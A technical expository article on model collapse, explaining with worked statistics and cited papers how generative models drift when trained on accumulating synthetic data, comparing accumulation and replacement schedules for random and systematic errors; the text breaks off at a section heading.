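# Model collapse when synthetic data accumulate and no new real data arrive

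## Training on generated data, and what "collapse" means

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when developers train generative models on the output of earlier ones. A generative model is a program that fits the statistical pattern of a large set of examples, such as sentences or photographs, and then produces new examples with roughly the same pattern. Until a few years ago, nearly all of those examples came from people or from nature, but then model output began to mix in. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite Altman for the estimate that ChatGPT alone accounts for a thousandth of all the words humanity produces daily. People post a good deal of that text on the web, where developers look for their next training set.

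The same happens with images. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from several older generators in LAION-5B, a web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Other developers use generated data on purpose because real examples are scarce or private. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give the example of synthetic health records. In both cases, models train on the output of other models, which raises the question of what happens if this continues for a long time.

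### The loop and its notation

The real distribution is the probability distribution that human or natural data come from. In principle, it gives the probability of every possible sentence or picture. The model is trained to reproduce this distribution, but developers cannot observe it directly, so they work from samples. Real data are samples from the real distribution, and synthetic data are samples from a trained model.

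The loop begins with a pool of N_0 real samples. One generation of the loop consists of training a model on the pool, drawing new samples from that model and adding them to the pool. If generation t adds n_t samples, then after it the pool holds

N_t = N_0 + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t

samples. The sequence n_1, n_2, … is the schedule, and it expresses the rate at which generated data enter. The synthetic share is the fraction of the pool that is synthetic, 1 − N_0/N_t. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 real samples and every generation adds another 1,000. The synthetic share is 50% after the first generation and 90% after the ninth. In this steady case, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out, real data make up 1/G of what the model at generation G trains on, a fraction that dwindles to nothing. A faster schedule gets there sooner: if each generation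 doubles the pool, the synthetic share passes 99.9% after ten.

This workflow, in which nothing leaves the pool, is called accumulation. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output, so the real data drop out after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and reported that error stayed bounded under accumulation but kept rising under replacement. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a subset of fixed size, because training on the whole pool soon takes too much compute.

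### The 2024 *Nature* paper

The term "model collapse" dates from 2023, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint called *The Curse of Recursion*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Nature* in July 2024, reached a much wider public. It defines collapse as a degenerative process in which model-generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. The model first loses the tails of the distribution (its rare cases), and in a later stage its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has much less variety.

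They trace the process to three sources of error. Statistical error comes from training on a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows. Expressivity error arises when the model is too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity.

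For the mathematics they write the data at the next generation as a mixture,

p_(i+1) = α_i p_θ(i+1) + β_i p_i + γ_i p_0,

where p_θ(i+1) is the newest model's distribution, p_i the distribution behind the previous generation's data and p_0 the original one. The weights α_i, β_i and γ_i sum to 1. Then they set β_i = γ_i = 0, which leaves only the newest model's output: replacement, in other words. The article as first printed had the wrong letters at this very spot, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put them right the following March.

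Two results follow from that choice. The simpler one assumes that the data can take only a fixed list of values and that each model copies the proportions in its training sample perfectly. A value with a probability below one in M appears, on average, less than once in M samples. Once it is missing from a sample, the next model gives it no probability, and it cannot come back. After enough generations, only one value remains. The other result concerns a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose mean and spread are re-estimated in each generation from a fixed number of samples. The spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data goes to infinity.

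Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then had each model write an artificial dataset of the same size and fine-tuned the next one on that alone. Over the generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but recognisable passage on architecture, while the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly.

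The theory and the headline experiment both concern replacement, but the diagram at the front of the article shows something closer to accumulation, with new synthetic data joining the old. Its caption presents this as what happens on the internet. Much of the later argument grew out of this mismatch. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve the original data and keep getting new data that language models did not write.

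### The claim and its premises

The claim at issue extends the worry to pools that keep their real data. The claim is that if the stock of real data is fixed and generated data are added indefinitely without selection, the models end up away from the real distribution, whatever the schedule.

Alemohammad and colleagues published an early and strong version of this claim for image models, writing that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of quality or diversity. The idea has persisted, and *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarizes their conclusion as covering any self-consuming pipeline that lacks fresh data. The present claim is more cautious in that it concerns where the models end up and leaves open how bad that outcome is. It is also bolder, because "whatever the schedule" covers adding one sample per generation as well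 as a pool that doubles each generation.

It rests on five premises.

- The stock of real data is finite. It may be enormous, but N_0 is a fixed number.
- No fresh real data arrive. After the first generation, every new sample in the pool comes from a model.
- Nobody curates the synthetic data, which means that nobody selects, checks or corrects them before they enter.
- All data count equally in training. Developers could instead give the original real data a fixed weight in every training run, however large the pool becomes. That practice is anchoring, and the claim assumes that they do not use it, perhaps because they can no longer tell which samples are real.
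- Synthetic data keep coming. Since each addition is at least one sample, the pool eventually passes any size one cares to name, and the synthetic share approaches 100%.

The first three premises together describe what *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls a closed loop, in which the initial real dataset is the only outside information about the real distribution. The same paper lists ways outside information can get back in: a verifier that oversees the selection of synthetic data, external guidance during generation, or new real data. Each of these breaks a premise, so the claim does not cover a loop that uses any of them.

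### Five senses of "collapse"

A model that ends up away from the real distribution has not necessarily collapsed, and people use "collapse" to mean quite different things. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 prominent papers by hand and found eight definitions, some explicit and many implicit. Three concern the model's average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise compared with training on real data alone, and a rise without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole clusters of the real data vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model begins producing things with no counterpart in the real data. The last is a change in the scaling law, the regular relation between the amount of training data and performance.

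Five senses of "collapse" are enough to judge the claim. Four of them come from that list, and the first is weaker than almost every sense on it.

The model never reaches the real distribution. If the only real data are ten tosses of a fair coin and six are heads, the model learns that heads come up 60% of the time. If its synthetic tosses are also exactly 60% heads, adding them keeps the pool at 60% forever. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, for a perfect learner, adding the model's own samples leaves the pool's distribution unchanged, and only new real data can change it. But a model trained once on the ten real tosses would also stay at 60%, so in this sense the error comes from the small real sample, and the synthetic data do no harm.

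The model's error settles above that of a model trained on the real data alone. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from ten real tosses. Its average squared error is 0.025. If we add ten random tosses generated by the model and re-estimate from all twenty, the error rises to about 0.031, because the new batch adds its own sampling error. Each further batch of ten adds less than the one before, and the error levels off near 0.039, roughly one and a half times its original value.

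Under replacement, the error grows without bound. Suppose a model estimates a population's average height from 100 people, and heights have a known standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The expected squared error of the estimate is 1 square centimetre. The next model is trained on only 100 heights generated by the first, so it keeps the first model's error and adds a new one of the same typical size. After 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 square centimetres, a typical miss of 10 centimetres. Whether an error can grow without bound depends partly on how it is measured. The squared error in estimating a fair coin's probability of heads can never exceed 0.25. Language-model researchers usually measure error by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. On that scale, a coin model that gives tails zero probability has an infinite error the first time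 a real toss comes up tails.

The output loses all diversity. In the coin example, with ten tosses per generation and replacement, a batch eventually comes out all heads or all tails. The next model then assigns that side a probability of 1, so every later batch contains only that side. This takes a dozen or so generations on average, and much longer with larger samples. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time it takes for a word to disappear under replacement is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus, and a Gaussian's spread reaches zero after about as many generations as there are samples in each.

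In one sense of collapse, more data stops helping. If the coin pool grows to a million tosses, all but ten of them from the model, the estimate still sits near 60%, whereas a million real tosses would have put it within about a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses the word in roughly this sense, and reports that collapse persists as long as the synthetic fraction of the training data does not shrink towards zero. In a milder form, improvement only slows. Yunzhen Feng, a researcher at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that with naive mixing "You can still obtain similar performance, but you need much more data", and so more computing and money.

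Wu and colleagues build the comparison with real data into their definition. For them a model collapses if its error, divided by the error of a model trained on the same number of real samples, has no upper limit. Applied to a pool that grows for ever, this is a severe test, because the comparison model's error shrinks towards zero and any error that merely levels off sends the ratio to infinity. (Wu and colleagues themselves treat accumulation over a fixed number of rounds, where the problem does not come up.)

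These senses differ in strength. Never reaching the real distribution is the weakest, and each of the other four implies it, as long as the real data have some variety to lose. More data ceasing to help is nearly as weak, because a model can meet that description while performing exactly as well as it did when its real data ran out. An error that settles above the real-data model's is a real loss of performance, though possibly a small one. Only unbounded error and the loss of all diversity match the popular picture of ruined models, and neither implies the other. The height model's error grows without limit while the model still produces a full range of heights, and the coin model ends up producing only one side while its squared error stops at 0.25.

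As worded, the claim covers only the weakest sense of collapse. It could be true in that sense for every schedule and still be false in every sense that would alarm anyone.

### How the senses get confused

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive versions of the image generator StyleGAN2 on a fixed set of face photographs plus a growing pool of synthetic faces. They measured the gap between generated and real images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the two sets look more alike. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as degradation. Their formal definition requires only that the expected distance from the real distribution grow over the generations, and for several generations it did. Gerstgrasser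 and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because their theory defines collapse as a test error that diverges to infinity. Both readings fit the curve, since the error settled well above its starting point but did not grow without bound.

The meaning of "collapse" also shifts within single papers. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of the 2023 preprint by Shumailov's group, which defines collapse by vanishing tails and blurred clusters, but whose theorem about Gaussians proves that the expected distance from the original goes to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues split this distance into a part for the mean and a part for the spread, and show that it grows because the mean takes a random walk away from its starting point, not because the spread shrinks. (They mistakenly have the spread's part going to zero, though a curve with no spread left still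 differs from one that has some. That part stays bounded, so their conclusion holds.) The expected distance is an average over many possible runs. In any one run, the mean stops moving once the spread has gone, so the distance stays finite.

In the language-model experiment in the same preprint, perplexity rose, came partly back down and then levelled off above that of the first model. The group called this collapse because later models had begun to write text that the original would never have produced, but it isn't collapse if the term means diverging error.

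The confusion also appears in surveys. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. The first claim fits work on scaling, where collapse means that additional data stop improving the model. They take the second from *The Curse of Recursion*, where the theory discards the real data. Together, the claims suggest that a small amount of generated text permanently ruins a model, which neither line of research shows. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates the two meanings better. It concludes that careful accumulation can avoid the catastrophic outcomes, but that synthetic data still cause trouble for scaling and generalisation.

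### The case that the catastrophic senses are unrealistic

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the alarming predictions come from set-ups that do not resemble how companies train their largest models. In their description, computing power and datasets both keep growing. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion tokens (word-pieces) in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Filtering also improves, synthetic data accumulate alongside old and new real data, and the real fraction falls, though possibly not to zero. They contrast this with the assumption behind most of the early warnings, that all existing data is discarded after each round of training and the next model learns only from its predecessor.

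Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same standard to guarantees against collapse. A well-known one, by Bertrand and colleagues, assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model trained this way. Another, which relies on editing the synthetic data, requires the number of edits to fall by a fixed proportion every generation, so most of the training data end up real anyway.

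They also estimate how long collapse would take. In the toy model, where data take a fixed list of values and each generation copies the proportions of its sample, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Public text alone comes to about a quadrillion tokens. They calculate that with that much data, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

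That last figure deserves less weight than the rest. Random sampling is the only source of error in the toy model, but real models also err because of limited capacity and imperfect training, as Shumailov and colleagues had already noted. A very long timescale for sampling error alone is no evidence about the other sources. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the calculation "for the sake of argument" and add that variety starts to decline well before the point of total collapse that they calculate.

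Their forecast depends on the sense of "collapse". They expect no catastrophic or unbounded rise in average error as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. They do expect models to lose some rare cases and some clusters of the real data, though they don't know how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. Yarin Gal of Oxford, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, similarly told Communications of the ACM that collapse is an important consideration but not the imminent disaster described in some news coverage.

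The objection to replacement does not affect the claim about closed pools, which already assumes accumulation. The optimism about average error depends on improving data quality and on new real data, which the claim rules out by premise. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of the theorems they rely on hold only if the generation of synthetic data grows no faster than linearly. A claim about every schedule must also cover faster growth.

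## When a model's only error is random: a permanent but limited drift at any rate

The words "whatever the schedule" are easiest to test on a model whose only fault is that it saw a limited sample. Such a model has purely random error, which comes from the luck of the sample and averages to zero over many repetitions. A model that errs in the same direction every time behaves very differently. For a model with only random error, a few lines of algebra cover every possible schedule. The loop permanently moves such a model away from what the real data showed, but the expected squared error never reaches twice its starting value.

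### Estimating an average

Suppose the real distribution has an unknown mean and a known variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and the pool starts with N_0 real samples. The model is a single number, the average of the pool. Its starting value, m_0, is based on the real data alone and has an expected squared error of s²/N_0, the variance of an average of N_0 samples. In the earlier example of 100 people whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, this error is 1 square centimetre.

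In generation t the model draws n_t samples from a distribution with mean m_(t−1) and variance s², and all of them go into the pool. If b_t is the average of the new batch, the new estimate is

m_t = m_(t−1) + (n_t/N_t) × (b_t − m_(t−1)).

The estimate moves towards the batch average by a fraction equal to the batch's share of the pool.

The model draws its samples around m_(t−1), so the expected value of b_t is m_(t−1) and the expected move is zero. This makes m_t a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The textbook example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down even though the expected change from each bet is zero.

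The size of the moves follows from the batch size. The gap b_t − m_(t−1) has variance s²/n_t, and multiplying it by n_t/N_t multiplies the variance by the square of that fraction. Generation t therefore adds

(n_t/N_t)² × s²/n_t = s² n_t/N_t².

Each move has an expected value of zero whatever came before it, so moves in different generations are uncorrelated and their variances simply add up. After T generations the expected squared error is

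s²/N_0 + s² (n_1/N_1² + n_2/N_2² + … + n_T/N_T²).

To see how large the sum can get, replace one of the two factors N_t in each denominator with the smaller number N_(t−1). This makes each term larger:

n_t/N_t² < n_t/(N_(t−1) N_t) = 1/N_(t−1) − 1/N_t.

The equality holds because n_t is N_t − N_(t−1). When we add up the right-hand sides, the middle terms cancel and leave 1/N_0 − 1/N_T, which is less than 1/N_0. So all the synthetic data ever added contribute less than s²/N_0 to the error, and the total stays below 2s²/N_0. We assumed nothing about the batch sizes, so this bound holds for every schedule. In the height example, the typical miss grows from 1 centimetre to at most about 1.4.

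The schedule does affect how much of this allowance the loop uses up.

| How the synthetic data arrive | Final expected squared error, as a multiple of the real-only error |
|---|---|
| One sample at a time | just under 2 |
| Equal batches, each as large as the real data | 1.645 (π²/6) |
| The pool doubles each generation | 1.5 |
| The pool grows tenfold each generation | 1.1 |
| One batch 1,000 times the size of the real data, then anything | between 1.001 and 1.002 |
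| Replacement with equal batches, after t synthetic generations | 1 + t |

When a model's only error is random, adding synthetic data one sample at a time does the most damage. A single sample can fall far from the current estimate, and in a small pool it has enough weight to shift that estimate. The next sample is then drawn from around the shifted value. The average of a huge batch is very close to the current estimate, so the batch hardly moves the model, and the pool is then so large that later additions hardly move it either. If the pool grows by a constant factor r each generation, the expected squared error ends up at 1 + 1/r times its original value, so faster growth leaves less error.

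Every entry in the table is above 1 because each addition of synthetic data adds some variance. No schedule returns the model to the true distribution, but the error stays bounded under all of them when data accumulate.

These are averages over many runs of the loop, and a single run can improve by chance. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculated the probability that a later model lands closer to the truth than the model trained on real data. They found that under replacement this probability is below one half for every schedule. Their formula depends only on the total variance that the synthetic generations add, so it also applies to the accumulating average, where the probability is about 35% when samples arrive one at a time and 38% with equal batches. This probability falls quickly as the model has more to estimate. With 100 separate averages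 and equal batches, the chance that the whole set ends up closer to the truth is below one in 10,000.

A martingale with bounded variance also converges, so with probability 1 the estimate in a run approaches a limit. The limit is random, so a second run from the same real data would approach a different one. Josef Ott proved this in the master's thesis *Context Collapse* for equal batches when the model has to estimate both the mean and the spread of a Gaussian.

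The spread shrinks only slightly. When the model uses the pool's own variance, generation t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − n_t/N_t², the same fraction as before. By the same cancelling sum, the synthetic data can never remove more than a fraction 1/N_0 of the expected variance. With batches of 100, Ott's formula puts the final expected variance about 1.6% below the true value. One percentage point of that comes from fitting a curve to 100 real samples and would be there without any synthetic data.

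### Tokens and the Pólya urn

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, and the same reasoning applies to the share of each token. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the real data are six As and four Bs. The model learns to generate A with probability 0.6. It generates one token, which is added to the data, and then learns the shares again from all eleven tokens.

This is a Pólya urn, a classic problem in probability. An urn holds six white balls and four black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour drawn a little more likely next time.

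If the first new token is an A, the share of A rises to 7/11, or about 0.636. If it is a B, the share falls to 6/11, or about 0.545. The first case has probability 0.6, so the expected share is still exactly 0.6. Each later draw also leaves the expected share unchanged, so the share is a martingale. It settles at a random value that follows a beta distribution (a standard distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1) with mean 0.6 and standard deviation about 0.15. In about a quarter of runs B ends in the majority, although A led by six to four in the real data. Fewer than one run in a hundred ends with either token above 90%, and the probability that one token takes over completely is zero.

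The final error is a slightly smaller multiple of the real-only error for tokens than for heights. When new tokens arrive one at a time, the multiple is 2N_0/(N_0 + 1), or 1.82 with ten real tokens. It is smaller because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome falls as its probability moves away from one half, so a model that has drifted towards one token produces less noise. This is also why the error in the earlier coin example levelled off at about 1.57 times its starting value instead of 1.645. A faster schedule narrows the range of outcomes for tokens too. If a pool that starts with ten tokens doubles in every generation, the final share of A has a standard deviation of about 0.11.

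Under replacement with ten tokens per generation, every run ends with all ten tokens the same, as in the earlier coin example. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* proves that the probability of ending with a given token equals that token's initial share, so 60% of runs end with only As and 40% with only Bs. The average share of A across runs is still 0.6, as in the urn, and the two loops differ only in how widely the outcomes spread around that average.

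Rare tokens can be lost in a different way. A token with a true probability of 0.01 is absent from a sample of 100 tokens with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. As in the toy model of the *Nature* paper, a model that copies the proportions in its data can never bring a missing token back, whatever the schedule. This loss happens when the real sample is taken, before the loop begins, so a model trained once on the real data is also missing those tokens.

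When data accumulate, a token in the pool can never disappear from it, but it can become much rarer. If a token appears once in 100 real samples and the pool grows one token at a time, the token's share settles at 1% on average, but there is about a 9% chance that it settles below 0.1%. If each generation of 100 samples instead replaces the previous one, the approximation in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* gives the same token about a one in six chance of surviving ten generations.

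Actual language models do not copy proportions exactly. Their final step gives every token some probability, however small, so a token missing from the real sample could still appear in synthetic text. But its frequency there would come from the model's design and its other data, since the real sample contained no direct evidence of how common the token is.

### Why the pool contains no new information

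Someone with the N_0 real samples, the training program and a source of random numbers could run the entire loop for any number of generations without collecting more real data. The random numbers are independent of the real distribution, so the final pool can't provide any information about that distribution that wasn't already in the original N_0 samples.

By the data-processing inequality, no processing of data, random or not, can increase the information the data carry about their source. The best possible estimate from the pool therefore cannot, on average, be better than the best possible estimate from the real samples. This applies to language models as well as to averages.

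*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a bound consistent with this limit for replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. The bound covers batches of any size. Larger batches bring the error arbitrarily close to that of the model trained on real data, because a model can copy its predecessor almost perfectly given enough of its output. No batch size brings the error below that of the model trained on real data.

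Because the limit is on the information in the data, a model that used its real data poorly the first time might still improve after training on its own output, but only by using the real data more fully. The simple average already makes the best use of its real samples, so every change to it is noise.

Under accumulation the real samples are still in the pool, and the extra error comes from not knowing which ones they are. A developer who could identify them could discard everything else and return the error to s²/N_0. Anchoring also requires the real samples to be labelled. Improving on what the first N_0 samples can support requires outside information, such as fresh real data. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) shows that even a very small outside source of samples changes the long-run behaviour. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the speed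 of recovery depends on the share of fresh data in each addition.

### From averages to regression and beyond

An average is a very simple model, and one might doubt that the factor of two survives in anything more complicated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance s². The first model learns the weights from N_0 real examples. In each later generation, the latest model labels the same N_0 inputs again, adding fresh noise of the same variance, and the new examples join the pool. The noise from batch number i enters when that batch makes up 1/i of the pool, so its effect on the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1/i². The expected test error of model number G (counting the model trained on real data as number 1) is

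s² d/(N_0 − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, the same number as for equal batches in the table. Under replacement, the bracket equals G. With ten inputs, 100 real examples and noise of variance 1, the error starts at 0.11 and stays below 0.19 under accumulation. Under replacement, it reaches 11 by the hundredth model.

The theorem assumes that N_0 is at least d + 2, that the inputs are uncorrelated and follow a standard normal distribution, and that every batch is the same size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left other schedules to future work. The cancelling argument for the average also works for linear regression if matrices replace the sample counts, so the expected squared error in the weights stays below twice its starting value for every schedule, whether the inputs are new or repeated.

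A footnote in the same paper describes an intermediate workflow that Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had pointed out. Each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the batches grow so that it sees as many examples as it would under accumulation. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, reaching about 5 times the starting value by the hundredth model and 7.5 times by the thousandth, and it keeps rising without limit. Accumulation therefore works partly by keeping older samples, which tie the new model to estimates that had drifted less, and not just by making the training set larger.

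Ott extended the regression result to new inputs in every generation and proved that the weights settle in each run, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues had bounded only the average over runs. He also showed that under replacement, with three or more input variables, the error goes to infinity in essentially every run. This happens because the weights take a random walk, which eventually leaves any bounded region for good in three or more dimensions but keeps returning in one or two.

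In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Apratim Dey and David Donoho proved that the π²/6 bound for linear regression also holds for logistic regression, which predicts categories, and for exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes bell curves, coin tosses, counts and waiting times. Their proof shows that, as the batches become large, the errors of any such model across the generations follow the same kind of Gaussian process, so calculations for a simple model carry over to the others. The bound also applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is closely related to the loss used to train language models.

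Dey and Donoho express the result as an efficiency. Under accumulation with equal batches, a model at any generation is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the real data alone. Under replacement, the efficiency at generation G is 1/G, which goes to zero as G grows. They point out that Awan and Cai had already shown in 2020 that estimating from one round of synthetic data usually doubles the variance.

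Their framework also covers other workflows, such as the compromise in which each model trains on a random subset of the pool as large as the original dataset. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of the limiting process over 100 generations, with a model that estimates a mean from the median of its sample. The error seemed to level off somewhat above π²/6, but they could not tell whether it was still slowly rising. If the model uses a plain average instead, the method used above shows that the error levels off at about 2.9 times its starting value.

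This theorem has limited bearing on the claim because it assumes equal batches and a number of generations that stays fixed while the sample size goes to infinity. In the claim, the real data are fixed and the generations continue. The theorem also takes the distribution of the features as known. The last layer of a working language model is a form of logistic regression, but it operates on features that the rest of the network has learned.

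### A guarantee for smooth models, and two counterexamples

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) starts from the problem of the fixed number of generations. It studies maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable and is the basis for how developers train language models. Data accumulate in batches of n samples. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, with high probability, the distance between the parameters of model number T and the true ones is at most a constant times 1/√n. The constant does not depend on T, so the bound holds even as the real share of the pool shrinks towards zero.

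The theorem requires n to be large enough for the number of generations, T, but the required n grows only as roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand generations to a million doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the required n by about sixteen. For a fixed n, the guarantee covers only a finite number of generations. That number grows faster than any power of n, but its size in practice depends on a constant that the theorem does not specify.

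The proof follows the calculation for the average. Each retraining shifts the parameters by an amount that depends on the newest batch. To a first approximation these shifts form a martingale, and the variance of shift number t shrinks as 1/t², so summing the variances gives π²/6 again. Because the model is not exactly linear, there is also a correction, whose terms need not average to zero and whose sum can grow slowly with T. The condition on n keeps this correction small.

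The assumptions are of a kind that statisticians have long used to show that maximum likelihood works at all:

- Different parameters give different distributions, and every distribution in the family gives positive probability to the same set of outcomes.
- Near the true parameters, the logarithm of the probability changes smoothly as the parameters change.
- The data carry some information about every direction in which the parameters could move.

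Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately, and they point out that the final layer of a standard network never gives an outcome zero probability. The third condition is harder to accept, because large networks usually have many parameter settings that produce the same output, and the data carry no information about the differences among them. The theorem as stated does not cover such networks, though it could probably be restated in terms of the distributions themselves.

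Barzilai and Shamir showed with two examples that a method can learn well from real data and still be unsafe under accumulation, so the technical conditions are not just a convenience.

In one of them, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models can move a small amount of probability, controlled by a parameter α, from this interval to the one between 2 and 3. Half of the moved probability is spread evenly there, and the other half sits in a narrow spike whose position can vary from model to model. The spike gets narrower and taller as α increases. The true value of α is zero.

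The largest of n real samples falls slightly short of 1, so maximum likelihood sets α to about 1/(2n). The first model is still excellent, with only about 1/(4n) of its probability in the wrong place. But when it generates n samples, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The next model can then place its spike on that sample. A larger α makes the spike so tall that this single point outweighs all the other data, so maximum likelihood chooses a large α and the model ends up far from the truth, even though half of the pool is still real. The family of models in this example depends on n, so one could object that it was chosen to fail after the sample size was known.

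The other example avoids that objection by using one family that works for all n. The family contains a chain of intervals, and each model assigns a little probability to the next interval. Eventually a sample lands far enough along the chain to cause a spike like the one above. The total variation distance from the real distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, then reaches at least 3/8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of generations this takes can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. For example, it could be proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is only about 3 when n is a billion.

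Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that both constructions are artificial. The constructions depend on models whose output changes enormously when the parameters change slightly, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a counterexample could avoid this. So the examples are not evidence that language models collapse quickly, but they do show that keeping the real data in the pool is not enough to guarantee a bounded drift. A few odd samples must also be able to shift the model only a little. This is true of the average by construction, but may not be true of a more complicated model.

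### How fast batches must grow under replacement

Under accumulation every schedule keeps the error of an average bounded. Under replacement the schedule decides the outcome. Xu and colleagues describe the loop as a random walk of the model's parameters, in which the batch size sets the length of each step. For the average, if generation t draws c_t times as many samples as the real dataset of size n, the expected squared error settles at

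(s²/n) × (1 + 1/c_1 + 1/c_2 + 1/c_3 + …),

provided that the sum has a finite value. With equal batches it does not, and the error grows without limit. Batches that grow in proportion to t are still not enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also goes to infinity. Batches that grow as t^(1+s), for any positive s, are enough. If each batch is twice as large as the last, with c_t equal to 2^t, the final error is twice the real-only error.

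Ott proved that under replacement a Gaussian model's variance goes to zero if this same sum of inverse batch sizes is infinite, and has a positive chance of surviving if it is finite. He summarises this as a need for batches to grow faster than linearly, which is not quite sufficient. He counts one simulated schedule as safe, with batches that grow as i log i, but the sum of 1/(i log i) is also infinite. That sum grows so slowly that 2,000 simulated generations would not show the collapse.

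Xu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with three kinds of distribution, starting from 100 real samples and running for 2,000 generations. The mean squared error kept growing with equal batches and stabilised with batches that grew as t^1.1. But growing batches this slowly is an inefficient way to limit the error. For a plain average, the formula gives a final error of about 11.6 times the real-only error, and the 2,000th batch alone would contain over 400,000 samples. A pool that kept 100 samples from every generation would contain about half as many and have an error of only 1.645 times the real-only error.

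Averages over runs can also be misleading under replacement. In another simulation, Xu and colleagues started with a Gaussian of variance 1 and re-estimated the variance from 100 samples in each generation. After 500 generations, more than 70% of the 10,000 runs had a variance below 0.05. In a few runs the variance had grown instead, in one case to more than 10,000. These rare runs made the average squared error very large, although the typical run had lost nearly all its variety.

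All of these growth rates depend on the estimates being right on average, or nearly so. Xu and colleagues also considered biased estimators, whose errors lean in one direction on average. If the bias shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size, batches under replacement must grow faster than t² to prevent collapse. If the bias stays the same however large the sample, no schedule prevents collapse.

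## When a model errs in the same direction each time: drift without limit at any rate

Random errors tend to cancel out, which limits the drift they cause, but errors in a consistent direction add up. If a model always generates heights that are slightly too large, or slightly too few rare words, the next model learns from data that already contain the mistake and then makes it again. Accumulation slows this drift greatly compared with replacement, but does not stop it as long as the error keeps its size and direction and the pool keeps growing.

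### From the pool to the model and back

Let Q be the distribution of the pool, meaning the proportions in which different heights, sentences or pictures occur in it. Let T be the combined operation of training a model on the pool and sampling new data from that model, so that T(Q) is the distribution of the new data. T depends on the model's design, the training procedure and the sampling settings. If training and sampling were perfect, T(Q) would equal Q.

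In generation t, n_t samples from T(Q) join the N_(t−1) samples already in the pool. Apart from sampling noise, the new pool is a weighted average of the old pool and the model's output:

Q_t = Q_(t−1) + g_t × (T(Q_(t−1)) − Q_(t−1)), where g_t = n_t/N_t.

So the pool moves a fraction g_t of the way toward the model's output. If a pool of 100 samples receives 100 more, it moves halfway. The next 100 move it a third of the way, and the 100 after that a quarter. Under replacement, the data move the whole way every time.

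When a model errs in the same direction at every step, its total drift depends on the sum of the g_t. If its error is only random, the steps have the same relative size, but each is as likely to move the model back as forward.

### Why the steps never run out

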